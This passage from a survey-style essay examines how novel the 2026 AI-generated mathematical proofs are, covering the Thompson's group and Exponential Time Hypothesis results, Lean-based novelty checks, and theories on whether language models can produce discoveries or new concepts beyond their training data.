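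An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, May 2026). Their check established that the proof was correct, but not how new its ideas were. A better arrangement of points is a new object, but someone could find one by applying old number theory more cleverly. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes growing caution among mathematicians as such results accumulated. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter arguing that solving problems is only a proxy for conceptual understanding.

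The Jacobian conjecture, which Keller formulated in 1939, concerns maps whose coordinates are polynomials, such as the map sending (x, y) to (x, y + x²). This map's Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it stretches small areas, is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. Keller conjectured that a polynomial inverse exists whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant. A single polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the conjecture.

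In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, found with the help of the company's model Fable. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) reports that a computer can check the map in seconds, and that formal proofs in the proof checkers Lean and Isabelle appeared within hours. The counterexample works in three dimensions and extends immediately to every higher dimension. In a mailing-list discussion, *On disproving and resurrecting the Jacobian conjecture (1939)* (van Tol, 2026), Geoffrey Caveney remarked on how small and simple its numbers were.

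Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), considered it highly unlikely that brute force would find the map, despite its simple numbers. A rough count supports this. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree at most 3, have 60 coefficients in total. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3^60 candidates, or about 4 × 10^28. Something must have narrowed the search, whether a known partial result, an analogy or a suggestion from Alpöge. A short counterexample is very easy to verify but contains few clues to its origin, so tracing the idea would require a full log of the work.

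### Taking 38 proofs apart

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the families, chosen because their problems were prominent.

Claude Fable 5.1 did most of the reading. For each family, it read the manuscript, any Lean files and, where OpenAI had released one, an abridged summary of the model's reasoning. It usually picked out up to three devices, such as a lemma, a construction or a way of organising the argument. It then worked out what each device did in the proof, compared it with the most similar ideas in the literature and gave it one of four grades.

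| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New | No precedent found, although the parts may be classical | In the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a code whose noise rarely disturbs the honest decoder but shows up in every large enough family of linear tests |
| New combination | Known ingredients, apparently joined or applied in this way for the first time | The proof that all free group factors, a kind of infinite-dimensional algebra, are isomorphic |
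| Incremental | A refinement or variation of a known technique | A way of making a fluid flow carry out a computation by recording each step, which follows a 1973 method |
| Unclear | The text and the comparisons did not settle the matter | A large set of special constructions in the counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture about graphs |

Xie gives no totals, because many families contain devices of different grades. In the survey's overview tables, 11 families have the verdict "new", nine have "combination" and one has "incremental". The other 17 have mixed or hedged verdicts, such as "combination leaning new". The distinction between "new" and "combination" is not sharp, since even a "new" device may consist entirely of classical parts.

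Xie also describes eleven patterns that recur across the proofs. The survey highlights one of them, the use of an established method in a new setting. For example, a manuscript on the number of prime factors of nearby integers relies on a 2009 theorem about when simple circuits cannot distinguish random-looking bits from truly random ones. A proof about the volumes of convex bodies uses a map that a probability theorist published in 2019. Several other patterns also involve borrowing, such as using entropy to organise an estimate or introducing random systems into problems that involve no chance.

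Another group of proofs uses parity. In any network where every point has an odd number of links, the number of points must be even, because each link has two ends. One manuscript uses this to refute Kaplansky's zero-divisor conjecture, that in certain algebras two nonzero elements never multiply to zero. The proof expands a product into many terms and links equal terms. The terms' labels come from a finite geometry in which any two lines meet in exactly one point, which gives every term an odd number of links. Equal terms therefore come in even-sized groups, and they all cancel in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In a survey, Xie grades the proof as a combination, except for one step elsewhere in the proof that Xie considers new.

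Many of the proofs also show that something exists without producing a usable example. The proof that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at most about n^2.25 operations doesn't give a practical matrix size at which the method would be faster. The proof that five colours are not enough to keep points one unit apart in different colours doesn't give a finite set of points that needs six. Such proofs are harder to compare with earlier work by their results, because the new part is the argument rather than an object that anyone can inspect.

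### A 1983 theorem and Thompson's group

Thompson's group F consists of all the moves that stretch and squeeze the interval from 0 to 1 in straight pieces, where the slopes are powers of 2 and the breakpoints are fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, such as 3/8. In 1979 Ross Geoghegan asked whether F is amenable, and a five-page manuscript in OpenAI's release proves that it is not. A group is amenable if, for any finite list of its moves, it has finite sets that those moves barely change. The whole numbers have this property under addition. Adding 1 to each member of {1, …, 100} replaces only one of the 100 members, and the fraction replaced is even smaller for a longer run.

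Its unexpected ingredient comes from another part of mathematics. In ordinary space, every continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves some point where it was. In 1983 Benyamini and Sternfeld showed that this fails badly in infinitely many dimensions. There is a map f that moves every point of the ball by at least a fixed distance δ, yet never increases the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor L. The manuscript applies f to Thompson's group in four steps:

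1. It divides the interval into smaller and smaller pieces and gives each piece a "colour", which is a point in the infinite-dimensional ball. To colour a piece, it averages the colours of D separated smaller pieces inside it and applies f to the average.
2. It supposes that F is amenable. An element of F can carry any two separated pieces to any other two. Averaged over one of F's almost unchanged sets, the similarity between two pieces' colours is therefore nearly the same for every pair.
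3. If D is large, an average of D colours then hardly depends on which pieces it covers. The average m over one set of pieces is close to the averages inside each of those pieces.
4. Each piece's colour is f applied to the average inside it, so all the colours are close to f(m). Their average, m, must then be close to f(m) too. But f moves every point by at least δ, which is a contradiction.

The proof makes this precise with the inequality

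δ² ≤ L² × (4/D + 4(1 − 1/D)η)

where η measures how much the moves change the set, relative to its size. Suppose δ is 1/2, L is 3 and D is 288. Then η must be at least 0.35%, however cleverly someone chooses the set. Amenability would require sets with η as close to zero as desired.

All the main ingredients had already been published, including the standard test for amenability and the description of F as moves between divided intervals. Justin Moore had used colourings, though not recursive ones, in a 2013 reformulation of the problem. A search of the training corpus for the 1983 theorem would probably find it, but would miss the main contribution, the colouring rule in the first step. Only this rule connects f to F. Claude's search found no earlier version of it, and the survey's verdict is "new use; leaning new". The proof is a combination in Boden's terms, but it needed a link that neither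 literature contained, as did ProofCouncil's solution to the random string problem.

### An ancestor in the reasoning summary

The relativistic Vlasov–Maxwell equations describe charged particles that move at close to the speed of light in the electric and magnetic fields they create. The question was whether smooth solutions in three dimensions last forever, however large the initial data. An earlier theorem by Glassey and Strauss reduces this to showing that no particle's momentum becomes infinite in finite time.

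Earlier methods put a limit on the force at each instant. OpenAI's manuscript instead limits the net push on a particle over a short period, which allows for pushes that partly cancel. It follows that when the largest momentum is 2^n, it takes at least c/n units of time to double, for some constant c. The total time for N doublings is therefore at least

c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

With c equal to 1, ten doublings take at least 2.9 units of time, 100 take at least 5.2 and 1,000 take at least 7.5. This minimum time grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings can't happen in a finite time. A bound of c/n² would not have ruled that out, because its sum never exceeds 1.65.

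Cheverry and Ibrahim had already studied the change in momentum over time in a 2025 paper. The model's reasoning summary cites them six times, but their names do not appear in the manuscript. Xie's survey still counts parts of the argument as new, including its use of the slow doubling and a method of counting how often particles change direction.

The summary gives more direct evidence of the idea's origin than an influence function could. The model almost certainly used a source that the summary names six times. But the summary is abridged, so it may not show whether the model started from Cheverry and Ibrahim's idea or reached it separately and then recognised the resemblance. The citations alone also don't show whether the model remembered a paper or looked it up.

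Reasoning summaries can also support a claim of originality. In a manuscript on arithmetic progressions, the main device is a nested system of regions that stops small losses of precision from compounding. In the summary, this device emerges partway through as a fix for that problem, which makes it less likely that the model took it ready-made from a paper. In another summary, the Unique Games Conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a different prompt, which makes it less likely that a person had steered the model towards a solution.

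A source can influence a model without being named, and OpenAI had released only ten summaries for the 372 families when Xie examined the collection. In six of the 38 families, Xie lists closely related work that the manuscripts don't mention. For matrix multiplication, the missing work is a 2026 paper by Alman and Li, which may be newer than the model's training data. Without a record of the reasoning, nobody can tell whether the model drew on that paper or reached similar ideas independently.

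### One reused lemma, no new theory

A technique that helps with other problems, as Galois's groups of symmetries did, has a better claim to be a new concept. Xie reports one case, in a manuscript from the release that proved that a three-layer circuit needs an unexpectedly large number of gates to solve an explicit problem. The manuscript's central lemma starts with a long list of conditions, fixes some of the inputs at random, and rewrites what remains as a sum of simpler lists with positive and negative weights. The expected total weight stays bounded no matter how many conditions the original list had.

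Xie combined the lemma with known methods to extend the result to circuits of any fixed depth D from 3 upwards. For inputs of length n, the number of gates must be at least 2 to the power of a constant times

(n log n / log log n)^(1/(D−1))

This counts as reuse, but the two theorems are closely related, since both concern the same explicit problem and the same kind of circuit. If other mathematicians used the lemma in a different field, that would be much stronger evidence of a new concept.

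The survey found no new conjecture and no foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that reorganised large parts of geometry and number theory. This is weak evidence that the model couldn't produce one. The manuscripts answer questions that people had already posed, and there is little reason to develop a general theory when working towards a proof. Xie also selected the families for their famous problems, so a framework could appear in one of the other 334.

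The grades depend on AI readers. Claude made the original novelty judgements, and the later mathematical review, done with help from GPT-6, did not repeat every search. For some families, Claude made no new search and relied on what it already knew and a few papers it retrieved. A reader trained on much the same text as the prover may fail to recall the same obscure source. Gupta and Pruthi's experiments suggest that finding the source is the weakest step in such checks, and Xie gives a Russian paper from the 1980s as an example of what the readers could have missed.

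Like any prior-art search, the survey compares the devices with published work, not with the training corpus, which OpenAI has not released. It therefore can't show whether the model reinvented a device already in print, or whether it learned a "new" one from its own attempts during reinforcement learning.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Similar work to some of the results had appeared before OpenAI's release. For example, Tanaka posted a solution to Naimark's problem, about a type of operator algebra, on 22 September, two days before the date on OpenAI's manuscript. In October, models from two companies refuted the same hypothesis, which was a more striking coincidence.

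The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". With n variables, trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Many other results assumed this. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected lower bounds at "hundreds if not thousands" and shows how a weaker hypothesis could replace ETH in much of this work.

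OpenAI's paper bears the date 17 October, with a revision on 25 October, and Anthropic's is dated 26 October, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

Apart from the constant hidden in the O, the exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. With base-2 logarithms, the fraction is 1 when n is 65,536 and 0.5 when n is 2^256. The algorithm therefore has no obvious practical use, but it refutes the hypothesis because the fraction tends to zero. OpenAI also published a Lean proof with a slightly weaker bound.

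Самойлова (2026) reports in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI arranged for the complexity theorists Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its model's proof. A decisive step that appears in both proofs but in no earlier paper would be the most informative finding about where the ideas came from.

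Two systems probably wouldn't both find such a step by luck. If each had an independent 1% chance of finding it, both would succeed only once in 10,000 tries. But the companies may have tried their models on hundreds of open problems, which would make an occasional coincidence less surprising than that figure suggests. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because both models presumably learned from much of the same literature. Both could have learned from an obscure source that the experts don't know, or the problem may have only one workable route.

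If there was no hidden source and no leak between the companies, a shared step would suggest that strong models could reach the idea from the existing literature, not that the literature already contained it. The step would still be new to humanity, since specialists had worked with the hypothesis for 27 years without finding a refutation. But two systems reaching it within days of each other would make it look more like a discovery that several people make at about the same time than an isolated leap.

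Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler proofs that gave up the best running time for clarity. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) recovers the refutation within the theory of tensors, the arrays of numbers that also underlie work on matrix multiplication. Connections like this can make an idea look closer to known mathematics than it was, because a derivation is much easier to find once the result is known.

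Human and machine ideas are also hard to separate in the later work. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof in November. They say the main ideas behind its constructions are their own, but that ChatGPT was "invaluable in exploring definitions and proof approaches". *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites both companies' papers as well as Mazor and Pass's, and its acknowledgments credit ChatGPT and Claude with helping to explore proof ideas. Anyone who later uses such papers as a record of what humans knew will be comparing AI proofs with work that AI helped produce.

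### Novelty checks with Lean

Lean can verify a known theorem as easily as a new one, so a successful check says nothing about originality. Porto's system, AViD Journal, tries to add a test of novelty. It takes a mathematical paper, has a language model translate the theorems into Lean, and asks three questions about each one:

- **Does the statement already exist?** The system searches Mathlib, Lean's main library of proved theorems, and then two indexes with about 17 million statements from papers and books. It discards candidates that are known to be newer than the paper, and a language model compares the rest with the theorem.
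- **Is it trivial?** Six of Lean's automatic proof methods try to prove the statement, with a limit of 10 seconds each for five of them and 30 for the sixth.
- **Is the proof different from a known one?** The system compares the sets of earlier results that the two proofs use. If each proof uses four results and they have two in common, they share two out of six, which gives a distance of 0.67.

Porto tested the system on papers whose authors had withdrawn them as duplicates of earlier work. Porto learned more from the obstacles than from the scores. A Lean file can compile and still misstate the original theorem. The indexes often didn't cover the earlier work because it was too old. The preprint server also deletes a paper's source files when the author withdraws it, which makes the test hard to repeat.

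The first two questions help little with proofs of open problems. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would pass both, because nobody has proved the statement before and no automatic method could prove it in 30 seconds. The third question is the relevant one, but Porto has only tried it separately. In the experiments on real papers, the system translated the statements without their proofs.

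Comparing the results that two proofs use would also give only a rough indication of how similar their ideas are. A proof that translated a known argument into a different setting might look original because it used different library results. A proof like the one about Thompson's group could look ordinary if its new colouring rule were one definition among many familiar lemmas.

Li and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to study AI proof style. They had three models reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, giving them only each statement and the earlier results they could cite. Proofs from repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.6 shared about 68% of their combined citations on average, but a model's proof and Euclid's shared about 37%. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Euclid's.

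Most of this difference was in the size of the steps rather than in the ideas. Among the final versions of the Opus proofs, 68% followed Euclid's route in finer or coarser steps, and 27% took a different route. The share taking a different route was 7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 35% for GPT-6 Astra. Even a different route could have come from one of the many later geometry textbooks. The study also compares the AI proofs with only one human work, so it can't show whether they differ from Euclid's more than another mathematician's would.

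Li and colleagues use the phrase "building from the ground up" for the models' tendency to derive results from basic principles instead of citing established ones. If models also do this in research mathematics, borrowed ideas could be harder to recognise, because a proof that rebuilds a known lemma from scratch contains no citation to follow.

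## Does theory limit what a model can produce beyond its data?

Corpus searches, expert ratings and studies of proofs all assess particular outputs of particular models. A theory could show what any model trained on a given corpus can or cannot produce. One line of work uses corpus statistics to derive a limit on how many new true statements a model will make. Other researchers argue that language models cannot form new concepts at all, however much text they learn from.

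### Why a calibrated model must sometimes be wrong

In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala asked how often a language model must generate falsehoods, or "hallucinate", even if everything in its corpus is true. In their framework, which *Innovation* restates, each document contains one statement, and the corpus is a random sample of documents from a source that produces only true statements. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source contains a statement the corpus lacks.

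Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates it. The estimate is the monofact rate, which is the number of monofacts (statements that occur exactly once in the corpus) divided by the number of documents. If we remove one document from the corpus at random, the other documents lack its statement only if that statement was a monofact, so the monofact rate is the chance that a random document adds something to the rest. The chance that the next document from the source adds something to the whole corpus is almost the same.

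Suppose each of 1,000 short biographies gives one person's date of birth, and 300 of the people appear in only one biography. The monofact rate is 30%, so about 30% of new biographies should give a birth date that isn't in the collection.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities are right on average. If it gives several thousand statements a probability of one in a million each, their average probability in the source of its training data should also be one in a million. A model that only repeated the birth dates in its corpus would never be wrong, but it would not be calibrated, because those dates would make up 100% of its output and only about 70% of the source's. To be calibrated, it would have to give the other 30% to dates that are not in the corpus. Even with the correct year, a guessed date would be right only about once in 365 times, so nearly all of that 30% would be false.

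Kalai and Vempala's bound has the same form:

share of false statements ≥ monofact rate − calibration error − small terms

With a million documents, the term for sampling error is about half a percentage point at 95% confidence.

*Innovation* shows that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid falsehoods. A model innovates when it gives some probability to statements outside its corpus, and a calibrated model with a large missing mass must do so. Any model that innovates will very probably state falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. The reverse also holds, because the corpus contains no falsehoods and a model that states one must be innovating. Collecting more data does not solve the problem as long as the model still innovates.

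If this applied to science, almost everything a model added to its corpus would be false, but only on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that very few of them are. That assumption is reasonable for birth dates, which follow no rule, but wrong for a statement such as 2.345754 < 8.754, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can be right about pairs it never saw. If nothing in the corpus made one new statement more plausible than another, human scientists could not do better than guess either.

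The framework also uses an unusual definition of truth, under which a statement counts as true only if the source has some chance of producing it. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it states something Wikipedia would never contain, even if the statement is correct. A concept that the source would never express is false by definition. The theorems are about statements that are absent from the corpus but still inside the training distribution.

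### When the unseen has a pattern

A different theory assumes that true statements follow some rule, and its conclusion is nearly the opposite. In a 2024 theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, a learner receives more and more examples from an unknown language, which belongs to a known and possibly infinite list of languages. After some finite time, the learner can produce new strings that are all valid.

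A learner can generate valid new examples without finding out which language is the right one. Suppose the valid numbers are the multiples of some unknown whole number, and the learner has seen 12, 36 and 60. The unknown number must divide 12, so 24 and 84 are also valid. But if the valid numbers are the multiples of 2, a learner that kept to multiples of 12 would cover only a sixth of them.

Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, study this trade-off between coverage and errors. If the learner only ever sees 10% of the language and must eventually stop making mistakes, the best known method guarantees that it covers 5%. Strauss and colleagues let the learner keep making mistakes, as long as they make up an ever smaller share of its output. When the examples contain almost none of the language, this raises the guaranteed coverage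 from nearly zero to nearly all of the language.

The theorem shows that new output need not be mostly false when the truth has a pattern. But it is weak evidence about new concepts, because although 84 is new to the learner, the idea of a multiple was in the list of possible rules from the start. The learner also can't tell when its output has become reliable.

### A frontier of candidate truths

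Scientific facts are less regular than multiples of 12 and more regular than birthdays. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, therefore divide all possible statements into three bands:

- The observed band contains the statements in the corpus.
- The frontier contains unseen statements that the corpus makes plausible but does not settle. Given the corpus, each has a probability between α and β of being true.
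- The arbitrary band contains all other unseen statements, almost all of which are false.

A discovery is a true statement from the frontier. A model can favour the more plausible candidates, but the corpus doesn't contain enough evidence for it to reliably separate the true ones from the false ones. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods on the frontier therefore lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the model is expected to state between one and nine falsehoods for every discovery. Raising β towards 1 improves the ratio, but makes the candidates so plausible that confirming them is only incremental science.

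Uzunoglu and colleagues combine this exchange rate with the monofact rate to get a ceiling and a floor for the probability that an output is a discovery:

ceiling = β × (monofact rate + error terms)

floor = α × (1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − error terms)

Here ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that falls in the arbitrary band. The error terms are mainly calibration error and sampling error.

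Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 200,000 monofacts, so the monofact rate is 0.2. Let α be 0.1 and β be 0.5, and let half of the model's unseen output miss the frontier. Without the error terms, the ceiling is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the floor is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, so between 1% and 10% of the model's outputs would be discoveries.

The ceiling is loose because it allows for a model that never misses the frontier. If 20% of this model's output is unseen and half of that unseen output misses, discoveries can't exceed 5%. The table shows what 1,000 outputs would contain.

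| Type of output | If 10% of frontier candidates are true | If 50% are true |
|---|---|---|
| Statements already in the corpus | 800 | 800 |
| Unseen statements off the frontier, almost all false | 100 | 100 |
| Falsehoods on the frontier | 90 | 50 |
| Discoveries | 10 | 50 |

A calibration error of 0.05 would widen the range, lowering the floor to 0.0075 and raising the ceiling to 0.125.

These limits would apply to any learner with the same corpus, so they come from the evidence, not from the design of language models. They apply only to what a model writes unaided. An experiment or a proof checker supplies evidence that the corpus lacks, and can separate the ten discoveries from the 90 falsehoods. The systems that proved open theorems in 2026 could test their steps in ways the theory does not cover.

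### Monofacts in materials and DNA

The theory predicts that a model trained on more monofacts can make more discoveries. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on datasets with monofact rates from 0% to 100%. They first trained the models on 10,000 materials or 20,000 DNA sequences with answers only, then on another 4,000 examples with written reasoning.

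In the materials task, the model had to give a crystal's exact formula from a list of chemical elements, some target properties and the positions of the unlabeled atoms. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, the Materials Project, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 copy. A monofact was a set of elements that occurred in only one training example.

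In the DNA task, the model received a sequence of 200 bases and had to find the single edit that would change the sequence's activity by given amounts in three types of human cell. A sequence was a monofact if no other training sequence overlapped with it by more than 150 bases. The dataset came out in October 2024, after both models' knowledge cutoffs, so the researchers held out test sequences at random.

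In both tasks and for both models, the share of exact answers rose steadily with the monofact rate. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the targets at a monofact rate of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. Removing the crystal structure from the prompt lowered the scores but left the gain from a higher monofact rate almost unchanged.

These results support the direction of the prediction more than the formula. When the monofact rate is zero, only error terms remain in the ceiling, yet the model still found a fifth of the targets. It had 16 attempts and a detailed prompt. It had also learned chemistry in pretraining, which the monofact rate of the fine-tuning data does not measure.

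Uzunoglu and colleagues also checked several other explanations. More monofacts usually mean a more varied dataset, so they built datasets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 sets of elements. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. But in these datasets, raising the rate also concentrates the other examples in fewer sets. At a rate of 0%, every set has two examples, while at 40%, 4,000 sets have one example each and the other 1,000 have six each. The gain might come partly from training on several compounds of the same elements, which could help a model learn how formulas vary.

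The effect disappeared when gpt-oss-20b went through the second-stage data three or five times instead of once. Its calibration error increased with the monofact rate, and its discoveries stayed roughly flat. This fits the theory, which subtracts calibration error from the floor. Giving the model more time to reason raised its scores without changing the trend.

The benefit transferred only partly between fields. Adding DNA data with more monofacts to the materials data generally improved results on materials, though unevenly. A model fine-tuned on DNA data alone did much worse on materials, and the monofact rate of that data made no difference.

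The theory also predicts that more monofacts will bring more falsehoods, and this happened on held-out materials from the 2024 database. On the later materials, 98–99% of the model's outputs were already unseen, so a higher monofact rate turned some falsehoods into discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in which elements the newer materials contain, and note that the ceiling need not hold when the test data come from a different distribution. This limitation is important because new science often comes from a source that has changed.

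Contamination could have raised some scores. Claude Opus 5 was given the training answers when it wrote the reasoning for the second stage. Because the model dates from 2026, its own training data may also have included some of the test materials, and its reasoning may have contained hints about them. This can't explain the trend, which was already present after the first stage, before the models were trained on any of Claude's reasoning. Some formulas may also have been published before they entered the database, although before fine-tuning both models predicted the test materials less well than the training materials.

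Even a perfect score on these tasks would not show that a model can form a new concept, because each correct formula is a new instance of a known kind of thing. One training example lists iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony and gives the positions of 36 atoms, and the answer is MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆. There are 52,360 ways to divide 36 atoms among five elements, and known chemical rules, such as charge balance, narrow them down.

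The theorem can apply to concepts, since a sentence that introduces a concept is a statement. But to apply the bounds, researchers would have to count the concepts that occur exactly once in a corpus, which requires deciding when two texts express the same concept. They would also need values for α and β, which Uzunoglu and colleagues say are difficult to estimate even for ordinary scientific facts.

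### Can language models jump?

Zahavy argues that a language model could not have invented general relativity, and bases the argument on the kind of reasoning involved. It uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's three types of inference:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Metal expands when heated and this rail is metal, so it will expand in the sun.
- Induction infers a rule from many cases. Every metal rod we have heated expanded, so metal probably always does.
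- Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. The rails buckled at noon, so perhaps they expanded. Sometimes the explanation needs a new rule, such as that heat is the motion of particles.

Zahavy accepts that models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy also concedes that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. But they supposedly can't make the "jump" to a premise for which no text provides a template.

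The main example is Einstein's principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced it, because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly, apart from the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A system trained to reduce prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the principle either, since it was a premise. In Zahavy's account, Einstein reached it by imagining the physical sensations of an observer in an accelerating elevator, and language models have no such sensations. Zahavy's proposed remedy is a world model, a simulated environment in which an AI system can act and see what happens.

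Zahavy's own historical account weakens the premise about errors. Newton's absolute time contradicted the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations, and Zahavy thinks an AI system could find this contradiction much as it finds a bug in code. Such a contradiction is also an error that a system can try to remove. Zahavy replies that finding a bug is different from choosing the axioms that fix it. That is true, but the objection is then that the search is large, which is weaker than the objection that the system has no signal at all.

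Several replies reject the premise that a jump needs a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, cite Max Planck, who used mathematics and no imagined sensations when he proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy in units of E = hν. Planck's work is a good counterexample to the need for embodiment but a poor example of discovery without data, because he first found the radiation formula by fitting new infrared measurements and only then looked for a derivation.

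Balani and Panda think models lack a physical mechanism that makes errors consequential enough to force a change of rule. They cite evidence that the spread of a model's predictions hardly changed on harder causal tasks, even as its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This suggests that the model did not detect its own errors, but it does not show that a model would fail to revise an idea after an outside check rejected it.

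They also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as the effect of a particle, so general relativity can be derived without Einstein's elevator thought experiment. But Feynman already knew the answer and used physics that did not exist in 1911, so this is weak evidence about what a model could have found then.

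Farmer (2026) makes the narrower claim in *Abduction Without a Body?* that some abduction consists of recognising that two structures from different fields are the same. Farmer reports that a model, shown a figure from gravitational-wave theory, proposed that the figure's central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass, then verified the equivalence. If nobody had suggested the match to the model, this one case is enough to refute the claim that every abduction needs a body. Both structures were already known, and Farmer does not treat the case as evidence of general creativity.

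*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests part of the dispute by checking whether a model can give up its default answer when stated constraints rule it out. In the simplest puzzle, a hidden set contains a marked element, and the default answer is a set containing only that element. The constraints rule this out by requiring an operation that leaves the marked element in place, moves another element and undoes itself when repeated. Since the set can have at most three elements, the only solution is the marked element and two others that swap places.

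On the main version of the test, three models gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all 14 models, the default appeared only once in 13,300 constrained answers, so these models were clearly not limited to the most natural answer. But Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to work out what was wrong with the existing theory and what kind of theory should replace it. When Chauhan's agent was not explicitly told that the familiar law was wrong, it once reported the textbook exponent even though its own analysis supported a different one.

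### The convex-hull argument

Kimuya and colleagues use geometry to argue for a similar limit. They place a task beyond a model's "Novelty Horizon" if it meets any of three conditions:

- The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data.
- The task needs causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain.
- The task concerns something that first became known after the training data end.

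They hold that a model can't reliably do such tasks, and that larger models, more data or better prompts won't change this.

The hull condition is undefined until someone chooses a space for the hull. Kimuya and colleagues suggest token embeddings or other features but leave the choice open, and it can reverse the result. Suppose a model's training data contains winds from compass bearings of 10° and 350°, and the model has to handle a wind from due north. On a scale from 0° to 359°, north is 0° and lies outside the range of the data, but if we write 350° as −10°, north lies exactly in the middle.

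The hull is also a poor guide to difficulty. A point is outside it if it goes further than every training example in even one direction. A space with hundreds of dimensions has so many directions that most ordinary new examples are outside the hull, and models handle many of them well. Being outside the hull therefore does not by itself make a task impossible.

Kimuya and colleagues had a model write a program to generate measurements of a single electrical circuit, a short circuit with diodes, then compared the program's output with real measurements. Real voltage and current readings each have their own noise, so they never fit Ohm's law exactly. The program calculated one from the other, so its data fitted the law to within rounding error. Even when the researchers gave the model the full experimental procedure, its data were still in the wrong voltage range. These results are good evidence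 that the model imitated the measurements badly, but weak evidence on whether a model can form a concept.

### What the proofs of 2026 refute

The condition about dates conflicts with the AI proofs. A solution to an open problem first becomes known after the model's training data end, so Kimuya and colleagues' definition puts it beyond the horizon. But models have solved many open problems. Defenders of the argument could stress the word "reliably", since companies may have tried many problems and published only the successes. They could also point out that a harness with a proof checker is more than a language model. With either reply, they give up the claim that such results are out of reach for AI systems built around language models.

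Defenders could also say that the ideas behind the proofs must have been inside the hull already. Nobody could refute this without a specified space and access to the training data. The opposite claim is similarly hard to check. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that outsiders can't verify that a model's findings are new when they can't search its training data.

Zahavy's argument is harder to refute with proofs, because Zahavy already accepts that models can derive theorems from given premises. Zahavy also limits the proposal about world models to the physical sciences, and suggests that discovery in mathematics may have other goals, such as generality. But finding a proof takes more than deduction. The colouring rule in the proof about Thompson's group was a guess that turned out to explain why the theorem is true. A checker can verify the rule step by step, but no fixed procedure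 leads from the axioms to trying it.

If such guesses count as abduction, models can already do some of it. If they count as search, then part of Einstein's work was search too. Zahavy describes the years from 1913 to 1915 as a search by Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for equations that would satisfy Einstein's principles. The remaining dispute is about the principles themselves, and none of the AI proofs required a new premise about the physical world.

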